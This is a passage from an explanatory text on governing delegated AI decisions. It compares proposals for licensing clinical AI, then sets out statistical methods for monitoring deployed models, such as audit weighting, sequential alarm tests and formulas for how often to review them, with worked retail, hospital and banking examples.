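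Each of Utah's agreements covers one company and one service. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would set more general terms for clinical AI, but they differ on what a licence should cover.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes version 2.1, which the institute posted on 25 September. The bill would license a company as a new type of healthcare provider whose AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. A new provider would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full licence if its performance at least matched that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not pass them.

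The Cicero Institute's main argument is that patients cannot get enough care. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) cites rural hospital closures, scarce specialists and the choice developers face between waiting years for federal approval and releasing unregulated consumer apps. Without a licence, there is also no way to reimburse an AI service. The institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026) adds that a state should license AI as a changing clinical practice instead of regulating it as a fixed product. According to its *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026), the provisional period is meant to be the safeguard, because it gives regulators time to verify safety data before they grant full access.

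A provisional period is a good idea, and so is measuring the AI against human providers. But other parts of the bill let companies gain authority without evidence. If the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Patients could then receive care from a system that no regulator had assessed.

The bill also makes authority easier to grant than to restrict. The state could still take away one company's licence, but a rule that materially narrows what AI providers in general may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board. If monitoring revealed that such systems were unsafe for a particular group of patients, a minority of the board could block a rule against using them for that group. The institute argues that its approach protects against traditional professions that guard their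 economic interests. Bihorac replies that the two-thirds rule and the bill's cap on damages serve the interests of AI companies.

The American Medical Association's framework, published on 13 October, would authorise an AI system to perform a defined clinical function. A footnote distinguishes this authorisation from "licensure to practice medicine". Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises its four questions: what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. Stronger evidence is needed where failure would do more harm. Clinicians should revisit the questions about evidence and authority as performance, risks or the technology change.

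The association reasons that authority should follow evidence, and evidence always concerns a particular function. Good performance at renewing blood pressure prescriptions is not evidence that a system can diagnose chest pain. The association assigns accountability by the same logic, so developers answer for what they build, health systems for where they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Bihorac adds that a medical licence binds a person whom a board can examine and ask to explain a choice, while Cicero's licence would bind a company whose software makes the decision.

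Physicians, too, have an economic interest in this dispute, and the association's opposition to licensing AI as a physician would suit them even if the evidence for AI were excellent. Still, the association's framework is better suited to assessing competence, because a defined function can have a task scope, a comparator and a pass mark. A licence for a whole provider would need separate limits for each function to achieve the same thing. The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) goes some way towards this, with three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. The association's framework is weaker in another respect, because it is not binding and leaves healthcare providers to judge the systems they want to use.

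A third design combines a general licence with local control. In Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a licence sets the AI's overall scope of practice, and each health system decides which functions within that scope the AI may perform on its own patients. The health system can withdraw a function if local results fall below a threshold, and the AI must take updated tests of each competence every year. Local checks would catch problems like those with the sepsis model, which needed very different settings in different hospitals. But small clinics might struggle to do them.

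The federal government may override the states' choices. On 13 November, the agency that runs Medicare released a non-binding roadmap that favours a national standard and a "competency-based" route to federal approval, as National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports. The roadmap proposes that clinical AI should be "better than today". To apply that standard, regulators would first have to measure how often existing care goes wrong.

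## Monitoring performance between reviews

An organisation that has delegated a decision to an AI system needs to notice if the system gets worse before the next full assessment. Records of live decisions are useful for this because they are more current than the last test results and cost little to collect. But a failure rate taken straight from those records is often wrong, because people correct some errors before anyone counts them and check some decisions more closely than others.

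### Errors that reviewers fix before anyone counts them

Suppose the refund model wrongly refuses a claim, a member of staff notices and grants it, and the database stores only the final decision. Anyone who counts errors in the database will miss that one. Carlos Azevedo, in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking, because good corrected performance hides poor raw performance. In his worked example, a system has a raw success rate of 66.7% and reviewers catch 70% of its errors:

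corrected performance = 66.7% + 70% × 33.3% = 90%

A manager who sees only the 90% success rate after correction would think the system gets one case in ten wrong, when it gets one in three wrong. If the organisation then cut review to a random tenth of decisions, that rate would fall to 69%.

Reviewers' corrections also hide declines in the system's raw performance. When reviewers catch 70% of errors, a 10-point fall in raw accuracy lowers the corrected figure by only 3 points. The decline can even disappear if reviewers become more careful at the same time. For example, if raw accuracy fell from 80% to 66.7% while the share of errors caught rose from 50% to 70%, the dashboard would still show 90%.

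Azevedo wrote this preprint alone and tested its ideas mainly in simulation. The 66.7% comes from his model, which assumes a true success rate of 80% and discounts old evidence. In his simulations, policies that relied on corrected performance gave systems 36% too much authority, but that number depends on his assumptions. The masking formula needs much less support because it is simple arithmetic about reviewers who fix a given share of errors.

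Utah reported no serious safety incidents in the early months of Doctronic's pilot there, but a physician was approving every prescription renewal, so that result describes the AI and the physicians together. The physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, which is closer to a measure of the AI's performance alone, provided that seeing its recommendation did not sway them.

To keep the two measurements apart, an organisation has to store the system's original decision, any change a person made to it, and the final result. This is hard if staff quietly reroute cases or if several programs each keep part of the record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, identifies scattered logs as one obstacle. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on views collected from staff at more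 than ten federal agencies and from about 200 outside experts.

### Estimating the failure rate from selective checks

Once staff stop reviewing every decision, they naturally look where they expect trouble. The retailer might have software flag unusual claims, send all of those to staff, and add an audit sample, which is a set of other decisions drawn at random with known probability. One month's results could look like this:

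| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Decisions checked | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 |
| Errors found | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| Estimated errors | 100 | 450 | 550 |

Each audited decision in the unflagged group represents 50 decisions (9,000 / 180), so the nine errors represent 450. The estimated failure rate is 550 / 10,000, or 5.5%. The same weighting corrects a test in which severe cases are over-represented.

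Two simpler calculations give very different answers. Dividing the errors found by all decisions gives 1.1%, which treats the 8,820 unchecked decisions as correct. Dividing the same errors by the decisions checked gives 9.2%, which gives too much weight to flagged claims, since they make up 85% of the checks but only 10% of all decisions.

The second calculation can also change even when the model has not changed. Suppose the retailer buys better flagging software, which picks out 200 of the same 550 errors instead of 100. Staff would then find about seven errors in the audit sample and 200 among the flagged claims. The share of checked decisions that were wrong would nearly double to 17.5%, and a manager might conclude that the model was deteriorating, even though the weighted estimate would stay at about 5.5%.

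That estimate is still rough. Most of it comes from nine errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. If the retailer moved 500 of its checks from flagged claims to the random sample, it would nearly halve the uncertainty but find about 25 fewer errors to correct. An organisation should budget for both kinds of check, since random checks measure errors better but flagged checks find more of them to correct.

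Complaints are also a selective check. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. In the refund case, some customers will complain about a wrong refusal, but hardly anyone will report wrongly receiving £50. A steady complaint rate is therefore no evidence about wrongly granted claims.

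The weights are valid only if the cases to audit are chosen at random. A supervisor who picks "a few typical ones" will probably avoid the long, messy claims on which the model is weakest. Software should select the cases after the system has decided, so that neither the system nor anyone preparing the case can treat audited cases differently. Utah's plan to review 5% to 10% of renewals each month could support a good estimate, but only if it selects them this way.

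### Outcomes that the decision changes

The auditor also needs a reference answer. The outcome, seemingly the obvious choice, can be misleading when the decision affects it.

A model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the harm it predicted. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes this effect and explains that the apparent decline is faster when the model and the treatment are better. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records show 20 correct warnings and 80 apparent false alarms, even though the model was right about 40 patients. If the treatment had worked every time, all 40 correct warnings would have looked like false alarms.

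The harm occurs if developers retrain the model on those records, because it learns that patients like those it helped to save were never in danger. In 2023, Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, using models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, adds that the researchers held sensitivity at 90%. The retrained model therefore had to raise more false alarms to keep catching nine deaths in ten.

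One model can also spoil the data for another. In the simulation, a mortality model built after the hospital had started using a kidney model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. An organisation that monitors its systems one at a time could easily miss the cause of these losses.

Evidence from a working hospital is less alarming. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They used surveys and patient charts to follow 100 consecutive alerts and judge how often an alert prevented the outcome it predicted. They then simulated retraining with alerts that prevented the predicted outcome in 10%, 30% or 50% of flagged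 patients, and 10% came closest to what they observed. At that rate, the altered outcomes lowered the model's AUROC by less than 2% per retraining, although the losses accumulated.

These results are compatible with Vaid's simulation because the two teams used different measures and the damage depends on how often a prediction changes the outcome. Clinicians at St Michael's disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts and took more action on those they agreed with. A system with delegated authority acts on all its predictions, so it could alter more of its own evidence than CHARTwatch did.

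Acting on a bad prediction can also make it look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, the hospital withholds an artificial lung machine from anyone below 10%, and the patient dies. The death counts as a correct prediction, although the patient might have survived with the machine. Retraining on such deaths lowers the predicted survival of similar patients further.

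The best way to check a system's outputs depends on whether the organisation can safely act against some of them. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and see how many repay. A hospital can't withhold treatment from a random share of the patients it has been warned about, but it can ask experts to judge each decision on the information available at the time, without telling them what happened later.

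Colacci and colleagues tried retraining without patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and found that this may reduce the damage. But it also removes the model's genuine false alarms, which are among the cases most important for it to learn from. Either approach requires a record of whom each prediction affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start keeping one promptly.

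### Testing for decline as results arrive

Even when audit results are sound, the organisation has to decide when a run of failures is more than bad luck. Suppose the retailer tests each month's audit for a rise in the failure rate, using the usual 5% significance level. If the months are independent and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 months is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

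Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably take the next one less seriously. The retailer could make each test stricter, but it would need to know the number of tests in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) add in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that such corrections become too cautious when they ignore the connections between successive tests.

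A sequential test avoids the problem by letting the retailer check the results after every case. The easiest kind to understand works like a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the model's failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%. Each failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the gambler's money by 3. Each success is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the money by 97/99, or about 0.98. The alarm goes off when the money reaches £20.

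If the true failure rate is still 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (97/99) = 1

Someone who starts with £1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The retailer can therefore check the total every day for years with at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

Counting from the start of monitoring, the alarm goes off if this many failures occur within this many audited cases:

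| Failures | Within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17 cases |
| 4 | 72 cases |
| 5 | 127 cases |
| 6 | 182 cases |
| 8 | 291 cases |

If the failure rate really is 3%, the average wait is about 260 audited cases. The standard approximation gives about 230, which is too low because the last failure usually takes the total well past £20. A retailer that audits 180 of its 10,000 decisions a month would wait about six weeks, during which the model would make nearly 300 more errors than it would have at 1%. Auditing more cases each month is the most direct way to shorten the wait.

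The same test detects larger declines sooner. It needs about 100 cases on average when the failure rate is 5%, but more than 1,500 when the rate is 2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar result for its own method, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in errors. Slower detection of small declines is reasonable because they do less harm per decision, but a retailer whose pass mark is 2% should choose a bet that is more sensitive to rates just above it.

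A serious weakness of the simple bet is that a long good record delays the alarm, at a time when the retailer has grown used to relying on the model. After 1,000 audited cases at a 1% failure rate, the gambler would typically have about a hundredth of a penny left. If the rate then rose to 3%, the gambler would need more than 900 further cases to reach £20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising the alarm when any of them does. For this bet, that amounts to topping the gambler up to £1 whenever the total falls below it. The test then detects a rise in the failure rate to 3% within about 185 audited cases on average, even after years of good results. However, the retailer loses the guarantee that it will probably never have a false alarm. At a constant 1% failure rate, it should expect one every 2,500 to 3,000 audited cases, or roughly every 15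 months at 180 a month. That seems acceptable for a system that will run for years.

### Ignoring changes that do no harm

The bet requires the retailer to name two failure rates in advance, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's main method needs only the largest increase in the failure rate that the organisation will tolerate. The method calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from the original test. After each live case, it calculates a lower limit on the average failure rate since deployment, using a formula that remains valid however often the organisation checks the results. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

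The method responds to errors, not to every change in the incoming cases. If the retailer starts selling shoes, its claims will look different, but the model may decide them just as well. An alarm that went off whenever the claims changed would waste the staff's time. The guarantee holds even while the mix of live cases drifts.

The choice of formula matters at low failure rates. With 500 cases in the original test and a 5% limit on false alarms split equally between the two calculations, the simplest formula adds about six percentage points to the measured failure rate, which makes the alarm useless for a pass mark of 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter formulas that account for how little the results vary. They also allow a fixed limit instead of a comparison with the original test, which suits an organisation that has already written down a pass mark.

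Like the simple bet, averaging over the whole period can mask a late decline. A model that fails ten of its first 1,000 audited cases and ten of the next 100 has an average failure rate of only 1.8%, although its recent rate is 10%. Restarting the test from time to time helps with this too.

Any such test can only detect a decline in the measure it tracks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Researchers built it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from the next six years. Its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022, even though its AUROC improved slightly, from 0.860 in the original data to an average of 0.875 afterwards.

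Both figures can be right because AUROC measures only whether the model ranks patients in the correct order. If the model overstates everyone's chance of admission by the same amount, the order stays the same but the hospital prepares too many beds. A system that escalates cases below a confidence threshold could fail in the same way. Its ranking might stay accurate while decisions it gave a 99.5% chance of being right were right only 97% of the time, and it would then decide cases that it should have passed to a person.

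Hospitals began automating this kind of check before language models were widely used. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) described a system by Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues that compares predicted probabilities with outcomes as each outcome becomes known, and alerts technical staff when the two diverge. It also identifies data that staff can use to update the model.

### When the right answers are late or missing

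Every test described so far requires someone to determine whether the audited decisions were right. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can accept answers that arrive late or in batches, but late answers still delay the alarm. If it takes three months to learn whether a decision was right, even a perfect test could not detect a sudden decline until three months after it began.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect decline without reference answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, summarise two such methods, by Amoukou and colleagues in 2024 and Schirmer and colleagues in 2025. These methods estimate errors from the output of models instead of asking a person for the right answer. Their limits on false alarms depend on assumptions about how accurate those estimates are, which an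 organisation without reference answers has no good way to check. They also tend to need many cases. The obvious danger is that they miss a model that becomes wrong but remains confident.

Zhang and colleagues' own method is a compromise. It uses machine-made answers for most cases and a small number of true answers to correct them:

estimated failure rate = machine's rate on the unchecked cases + (staff's rate − machine's rate on the checked cases)

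Suppose staff audit 200 random refund decisions from one month and find 10 wrong, or 5%. An AI grader checks the same 200 and flags eight of those ten, or 4%, so it understates the error rate by one percentage point. The grader also checks the month's other 9,800 decisions and flags 3% as wrong. Adding the missing percentage point gives an estimated error rate for the month of 3% + (5% − 4%) = 4%.

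The combined estimate is more precise than the audit alone, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points compared with about 1.5. To get the same precision with staff audits alone, the retailer would have to audit more than 900 decisions instead of 200.

If the grader is poor, most of this gain disappears. A grader that found only four of the ten errors and wrongly marked two good decisions as errors would leave the standard error at about 1.4 points. But a poor grader would not bias the estimate, because the staff's answers correct for its average mistake. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to assume the grader is good. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit whatever the quality of the machine-made answers.

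The monitor can also adjust how heavily it relies on the machine-made answers, using only earlier results. In experiments on image classification, telecommunications and the monitoring of one language model by another, the method gave more accurate and timely results than methods that used only true answers or only machine-made ones.

The method still needs some true answers in every round. An organisation cannot use last quarter's 200 audited claims to estimate how lenient the grader is on this quarter's, because both the grader and the refund model may make mistakes on a new type of claim. If the organisation can obtain a few reliable answers each month, this approach looks better than monitoring with none. If no one can establish the right answers, the correction cannot be made.

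### Monitoring in practice

The methods are ahead of common practice. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted trusted standards for monitoring and could not say which commercial tools anyone had independently assessed. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure is reliable
- how people interact with it
- its security
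- its compliance with rules
- its large-scale effects on people

Competence falls mainly within the first area, where participants and the literature identified five problems: scarce reference answers, uncertain baselines, unset thresholds, the cost of tracking results over a long period, and the difficulty of detecting drift. An organisation that set a pass mark and kept its original test results already has a threshold and a baseline.

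Rao and colleagues set out to record problems and expert opinions, so their document does not tell an organisation which test to use. It also does not show how common each problem is, because the participants had an interest in monitoring. Its most useful warning for a delegator may come from a participant who said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

The written rule for changing stages should also name the person who receives the alarm and has the power to restrict the system. That person should first check the audited failures, because a new, stricter auditor can set off an alarm without any change in the model. They should also look for a common cause. If a courier changes the format of its tracking numbers, the refund model may wrongly refuse a dozen claims in one afternoon. The betting test treats those as a dozen separate pieces of evidence, so the alarm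 may overstate the model's general decline, but someone still needs to refund the customers and fix the fault.

In the meantime, the retailer can return to reviewing decisions before they take effect. This protects customers and produces reference answers much faster than the audit did. At 10,000 claims a month, staff who review everything would see more than 300 decisions a day, which is more than the betting test needs on average to detect a rise to 3%. They would have to record the model's decision before correcting it, or their corrections would mask the decline again.

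## Deciding when to review again

Monitoring measures how well a system handles the cases it happens to receive. In a full review, the organisation repeats the assessment with a new test that includes rare and dangerous cases seldom found in an audit sample. It also checks whether the task scope, comparator and pass mark still make sense. This can occupy several people for weeks, so the organisation has to decide when the next review is worth the staff time.

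### Dates, counts and triggers

An organisation can schedule reviews by date (such as every six months), by number of decisions (such as every 100,000) or by a review trigger, such as a model update. No single method catches every change, because only some changes are obvious when they happen.

| Change | Example for the refund model | What catches it soonest |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier replaces the model | Trigger, if the supplier gives notice |
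| New tools or instructions | Staff let the model issue store credit | Trigger |
| Shifting cases | A sale brings in thousands of new customers | Number of decisions, or an alarm from live data |
| Users adapting | Customers learn which wording wins a refund | Date |
| Changed standard of good practice | A new law entitles customers to a refund for late delivery | Trigger if someone follows the law, otherwise date |

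Triggers prompt a review fastest, but only if someone knows about the change. The retailer knows when its own staff rewrite the model's instructions, but it may not know when the supplier alters the model. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes. A supplier can add AI functions to a product that a bank already uses, and the bank may not realize that its risk has changed.

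A review on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone's complaint, which matters when users adapt, because there is no single event to report. Customers pass on a successful phrase over months, and none of them complains about getting the money. The retailer's own staff may also keep quiet about errors that suit them. Regulators warned in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on banks' models, that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage (text also published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation [FDIC], 2024). For example, a department that has to keep refund costs down has little reason to question a model that refuses too many claims.

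An old test cannot detect a change in the standard for a correct decision. If the law now entitles customers to a refund for late delivery, a model that refuses those claims can still score perfectly against last year's reference answers. Reviewers therefore have to update the reference answers before they run the test.

Scheduling a review after a set number of decisions brings it forward in busy periods, when a fault does more damage. But a system that decides 20 cases a week would take 96 years to reach 100,000 decisions, so an organisation that uses counts should also set a latest date for the review. Tomašev and colleagues make the more general point that fixed procedures for human oversight suit stable environments, while uncertain ones need people to step in as problems arise.

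### What to test after a change

A full review after every edit would be too expensive, so an organisation needs a shorter test to find which edits matter. It can run the same stored cases through the old and new versions and count the decisions that differ. If none of 300 decisions changes, the edit probably affects fewer than 1% of cases. If some change, staff can read those cases and judge which version was right.

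Some decisions will differ by chance, as the home-care scheduling agent's did, so the organisation should also run the old version twice. If its two runs differ on 5% of cases, and the old and new versions differ on 12%, the edit has probably changed how the system decides.

Reviewers should compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, because small changes add up. Ten edits that each alter 0.5% of decisions could together alter 5%, though each would look harmless compared with the version before it.

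SR 11-7 called for banks to validate "material changes" to a model. With language models, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material, as the one-line change to the scheduling agent's instructions showed. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough when model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications can change a system's behaviour.

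The main difficulty with an annual review is that the model can change between reviews. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, a bank that reviews each January will spend most of the year using versions it has never fully tested. The bank could ask to stay on a fixed version and review each replacement before switching to it.

### A formula for the interval

Unannounced changes still require regular reviews, and arithmetic gives a rough idea of how often. Suppose a bank lets a model decide 1,000 disputed card charges a day, and a full review costs $20,000. About once every 400 days, a change makes the model get an extra 2% of disputes wrong. Each error costs $100, so the average loss after such a change is $2 per decision.

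Let *R* be the cost of a review, *λ* the number of harmful changes per day, *v* the number of decisions per day and *ℓ* the extra loss per decision after a harmful change. If the bank reviews the model every *T* days, it can expect *λT* harmful changes between reviews. A change is equally likely to happen on any day, so it lasts *T*/2 days on average before the next review, and it costs *vℓ* on each of them. Dividing the total by *T* and adding the cost of the reviews gives the cost per day:

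*R*/*T* + *λvℓT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that −*R*/*T*² + *λvℓ*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = √(2*R* / *λvℓ*)

For the bank, 2*R* is $40,000 and *λvℓ* is 1,000 × $2 / 400, or $5, so *T* = √8,000, or about 89 days.

| Days between reviews | Reviews, per day | Undetected changes, per day | Total per day |
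|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $667 | $75 | $742 |
| 60 | $333 | $150 | $483 |
| 89 | $225 | $223 | $447 |
| 180 | $111 | $450 | $561 |
| 365 | $55 | $913 | $967 |

Reviewing annually would cost the bank more than twice as much as reviewing quarterly. Near the best interval, though, the total cost changes little, which helps because nobody knows *λ* accurately. If the bank's estimate of *λ* is wrong by a factor of four, its interval will be wrong by a factor of two, and its costs will be only 25% above the minimum.

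The bank can estimate *λ* from its own records. If the supplier and staff make nine changes a year and one in ten does harm, a harmful change occurs about every 400 days. If the bank has looked carefully for two years and found no harmful changes, it can apply the rule for a test without failures. The 95% upper limit is then three harmful changes in 730 days, which gives a review interval of 70 days. This is the cautious choice for a bank with a short record.

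Under the formula, the best interval also depends on volume, and it halves to about 45 days if disputes rise to 4,000 a day. A bank that still reviewed every 89 days would then review too rarely, and one that reviewed after every 89,000 decisions, or every 22 days, would review too often. Either schedule would cost 25% more than the minimum.

### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes that a harmful change stays hidden until the next review, but good monitoring will catch some changes earlier. If it caught half of them immediately, the bank would need reviews to catch only the other half, and the best interval would lengthen to about 126 days. An organisation that spends more on random audits can therefore run full reviews less often.

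The formula also assumes that a review always finds the fault. If each review finds a given fault with probability *q*, the fault lasts an average of *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) days. With *q* at 80%, the best interval falls from 89 days to 73, and with *q* at 50%, it falls to 52. This correction is too optimistic because it assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. A test that contains no disputes in Spanish will miss a fault in handling them every time, so the bank would do better to change the test than to run it more often.

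A third assumption is that *λT* is small, so that two harmful changes rarely occur between reviews. For the bank, *λT* is 0.22 and the chance of two or more changes is about 2%. If harmful changes came every 20 days, the formula would give a review interval of 20 days, and the chance would rise to 26%. The bank should then stop the changes rather than try to keep up with them through reviews.

Averages are also a poor guide when errors do lasting harm. If the model gets worse the day after a review, the bank will make nearly 1,800 extra wrong decisions before the next review, but it can repay those customers. A clinic whose system renews prescriptions might instead set a limit on extra dangerous renewals in the worst case. If it handles 50 renewals a day and a fault makes 1% of them dangerous, a limit of ten means a review every 20 days, whatever it costs. If that is too expensive, the clinic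 has a reason to narrow the task or keep requiring a doctor's approval.

### How evidence ages

Old test results lose value because something may have changed since the test without anyone noticing. Azevedo's *Minimal Oversight* represents this with two rates. New observations arrive at rate *η* and pull the estimate of a system's success rate towards the truth. Old records lose relevance at rate *δ*, which pulls the estimate back towards a starting value. Over time, the estimate settles at

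(*η* × true success rate + *δ* × starting value) / (*η* + *δ*)

In Azevedo's example, the true rate is 80%, *η* is 10 and *δ* is 2. The estimate settles at 66.7% with a starting value of zero, which gives the system no credit without evidence, and at 75% with a starting value of 50%. The gap between the estimate and the true rate is a deliberate penalty for relying partly on old evidence, and it is larger when the organisation starts out more sceptical.

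A retailer can apply the same idea to the number of test cases. It might decide that a result loses half its weight every six months. A test of 500 valid claims with no wrong refusals then counts as 250 cases after six months and 125 after a year. Since it takes 149 valid claims without a wrong refusal to show a wrong-refusal rate below 2%, the test stops supporting the pass mark after about ten and a half months. The evidence therefore has an expiry date, which is later for a larger test.

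The retailer should judge the half-life from how well its older results have predicted newer ones. A half-life also assumes that results age steadily, which is only roughly true. Last year's test is as informative as when it was run if neither the model nor the claims have changed, but last week's test may be worthless if the supplier replaced the model yesterday.

### Autonomy time

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before its quality drops below the required level. He calls this the autonomy time:

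autonomy time = (highest quality the system can sustain − required quality − allowance for complexity) / rate of decline

The top line of the formula is the system's safety margin. The allowance for complexity covers the quality lost when a workflow can take many different routes. Azevedo illustrates the formula with a reconstructed software-delivery process of 2,400 items, in which one model writes code and others review and test it. The process can sustain a quality of about 0.86. Subtracting the required quality of 0.75 and a complexity allowance of about 0.046 leaves a margin of about 0.064. If quality declines by 0.012 per time unit, the margin should last about 5.3 units, or 5.3 months if the decline is measured monthly.

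The margin between a system's score and the pass mark is useful for thinking about gradual decline, which the formula for the review interval ignores. A system that only just reached the pass mark needs another review much sooner than one that passed comfortably. If the margin is zero or negative, no schedule will help, and the organisation should improve the system or not delegate the decision.

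Azevedo says humans should intervene at least once per autonomy time, which is too lenient. The autonomy time is an average, and in his model a review at that point would come after the system had dropped below the mark in at least half of cases. His simulations confirmed that doubling the rate of decline halves the autonomy time, but the formula overestimated the simulated times by about 20%. The simulations also shared the formula's assumptions, so they could not show whether real systems decline at a steady rate. When random fluctuation matters more than steady decline, typical times are proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin cuts them to a quarter.

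Uncertainty about the margin is a bigger practical problem. Suppose the refund model wrongly refuses 5 of 500 valid claims, the pass mark is 2%, and the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. The measured margin is one percentage point, which would last ten months. But the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the model could have almost 17 months left or could already be below the required standard. With a test of this size, reviewers can use the autonomy time as a warning that the margin is thin, but not to set a review date.

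### From annual reviews to judgement in American banks

Banks have been reviewing their statistical models on a schedule since before most organisations used AI. Under SR 11-7, a bank was expected to review each model at least once a year, and more often if necessary, as well as validate material changes and fully validate every model at a fixed interval. In the annual review, the bank checked whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient, and it could simply affirm the earlier work.

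The regulators also wanted validation to continue when business was good, because estimates of risk can become too optimistic in calm periods. The same applies to an AI system after a quiet year. For example, a refund model's record doesn't show whether it can handle a product recall if it has never processed refunds during one.

Regulators have since dropped the annual minimum. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation and that it would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided the bank's choice was reasonable (OCC, 2025). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC in April, replaced SR 11-7 and bases the timing of validation on factors such as a model's purpose and how often it changes. The guidance is mainly for banks with more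 than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

There is a good case for this change, because an annual rule would have some models reviewed too rarely and others too often. The bank with 1,000 disputes a day should review its model about four times a year, but if the same model decided only ten a day, the formula would give an interval of almost two and a half years.

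The drawback is that the bank chooses the interval, while other people may bear part of the loss. If customers bear three-quarters of each $2 loss and the bank counts only its own 50 cents, the best interval for the bank doubles to 179 days. A fixed minimum crudely protected customers from that choice. Anyone who sets an interval should therefore count the losses of everyone the decisions affect.

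The April guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The models that change most often therefore have the least specific guidance on when to review them, though banks must still decide how to control them under their own risk management. The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap, but it is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements.

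One part of that framework would help a bank decide which systems to review first. The OCC explains that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. In the formula, *ℓ* rises with the harm from each wrong decision, and the model's sophistication doesn't appear.

### Planned changes and pilots' checks

Medical-device regulators can approve some updates in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can file a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, but a change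 that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not count as substantial. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, so this rule is still untested.

A retailer could draw up its own list of which changes need a full review. Staff might be allowed to add a new courier's tracking format after a short comparison test, while a new model version, a new payment tool or a limit above £50 would require a full review. The list saves time, but it depends on someone foreseeing which changes are dangerous, so the short test has to remain compulsory for changes that are thought to be safe.

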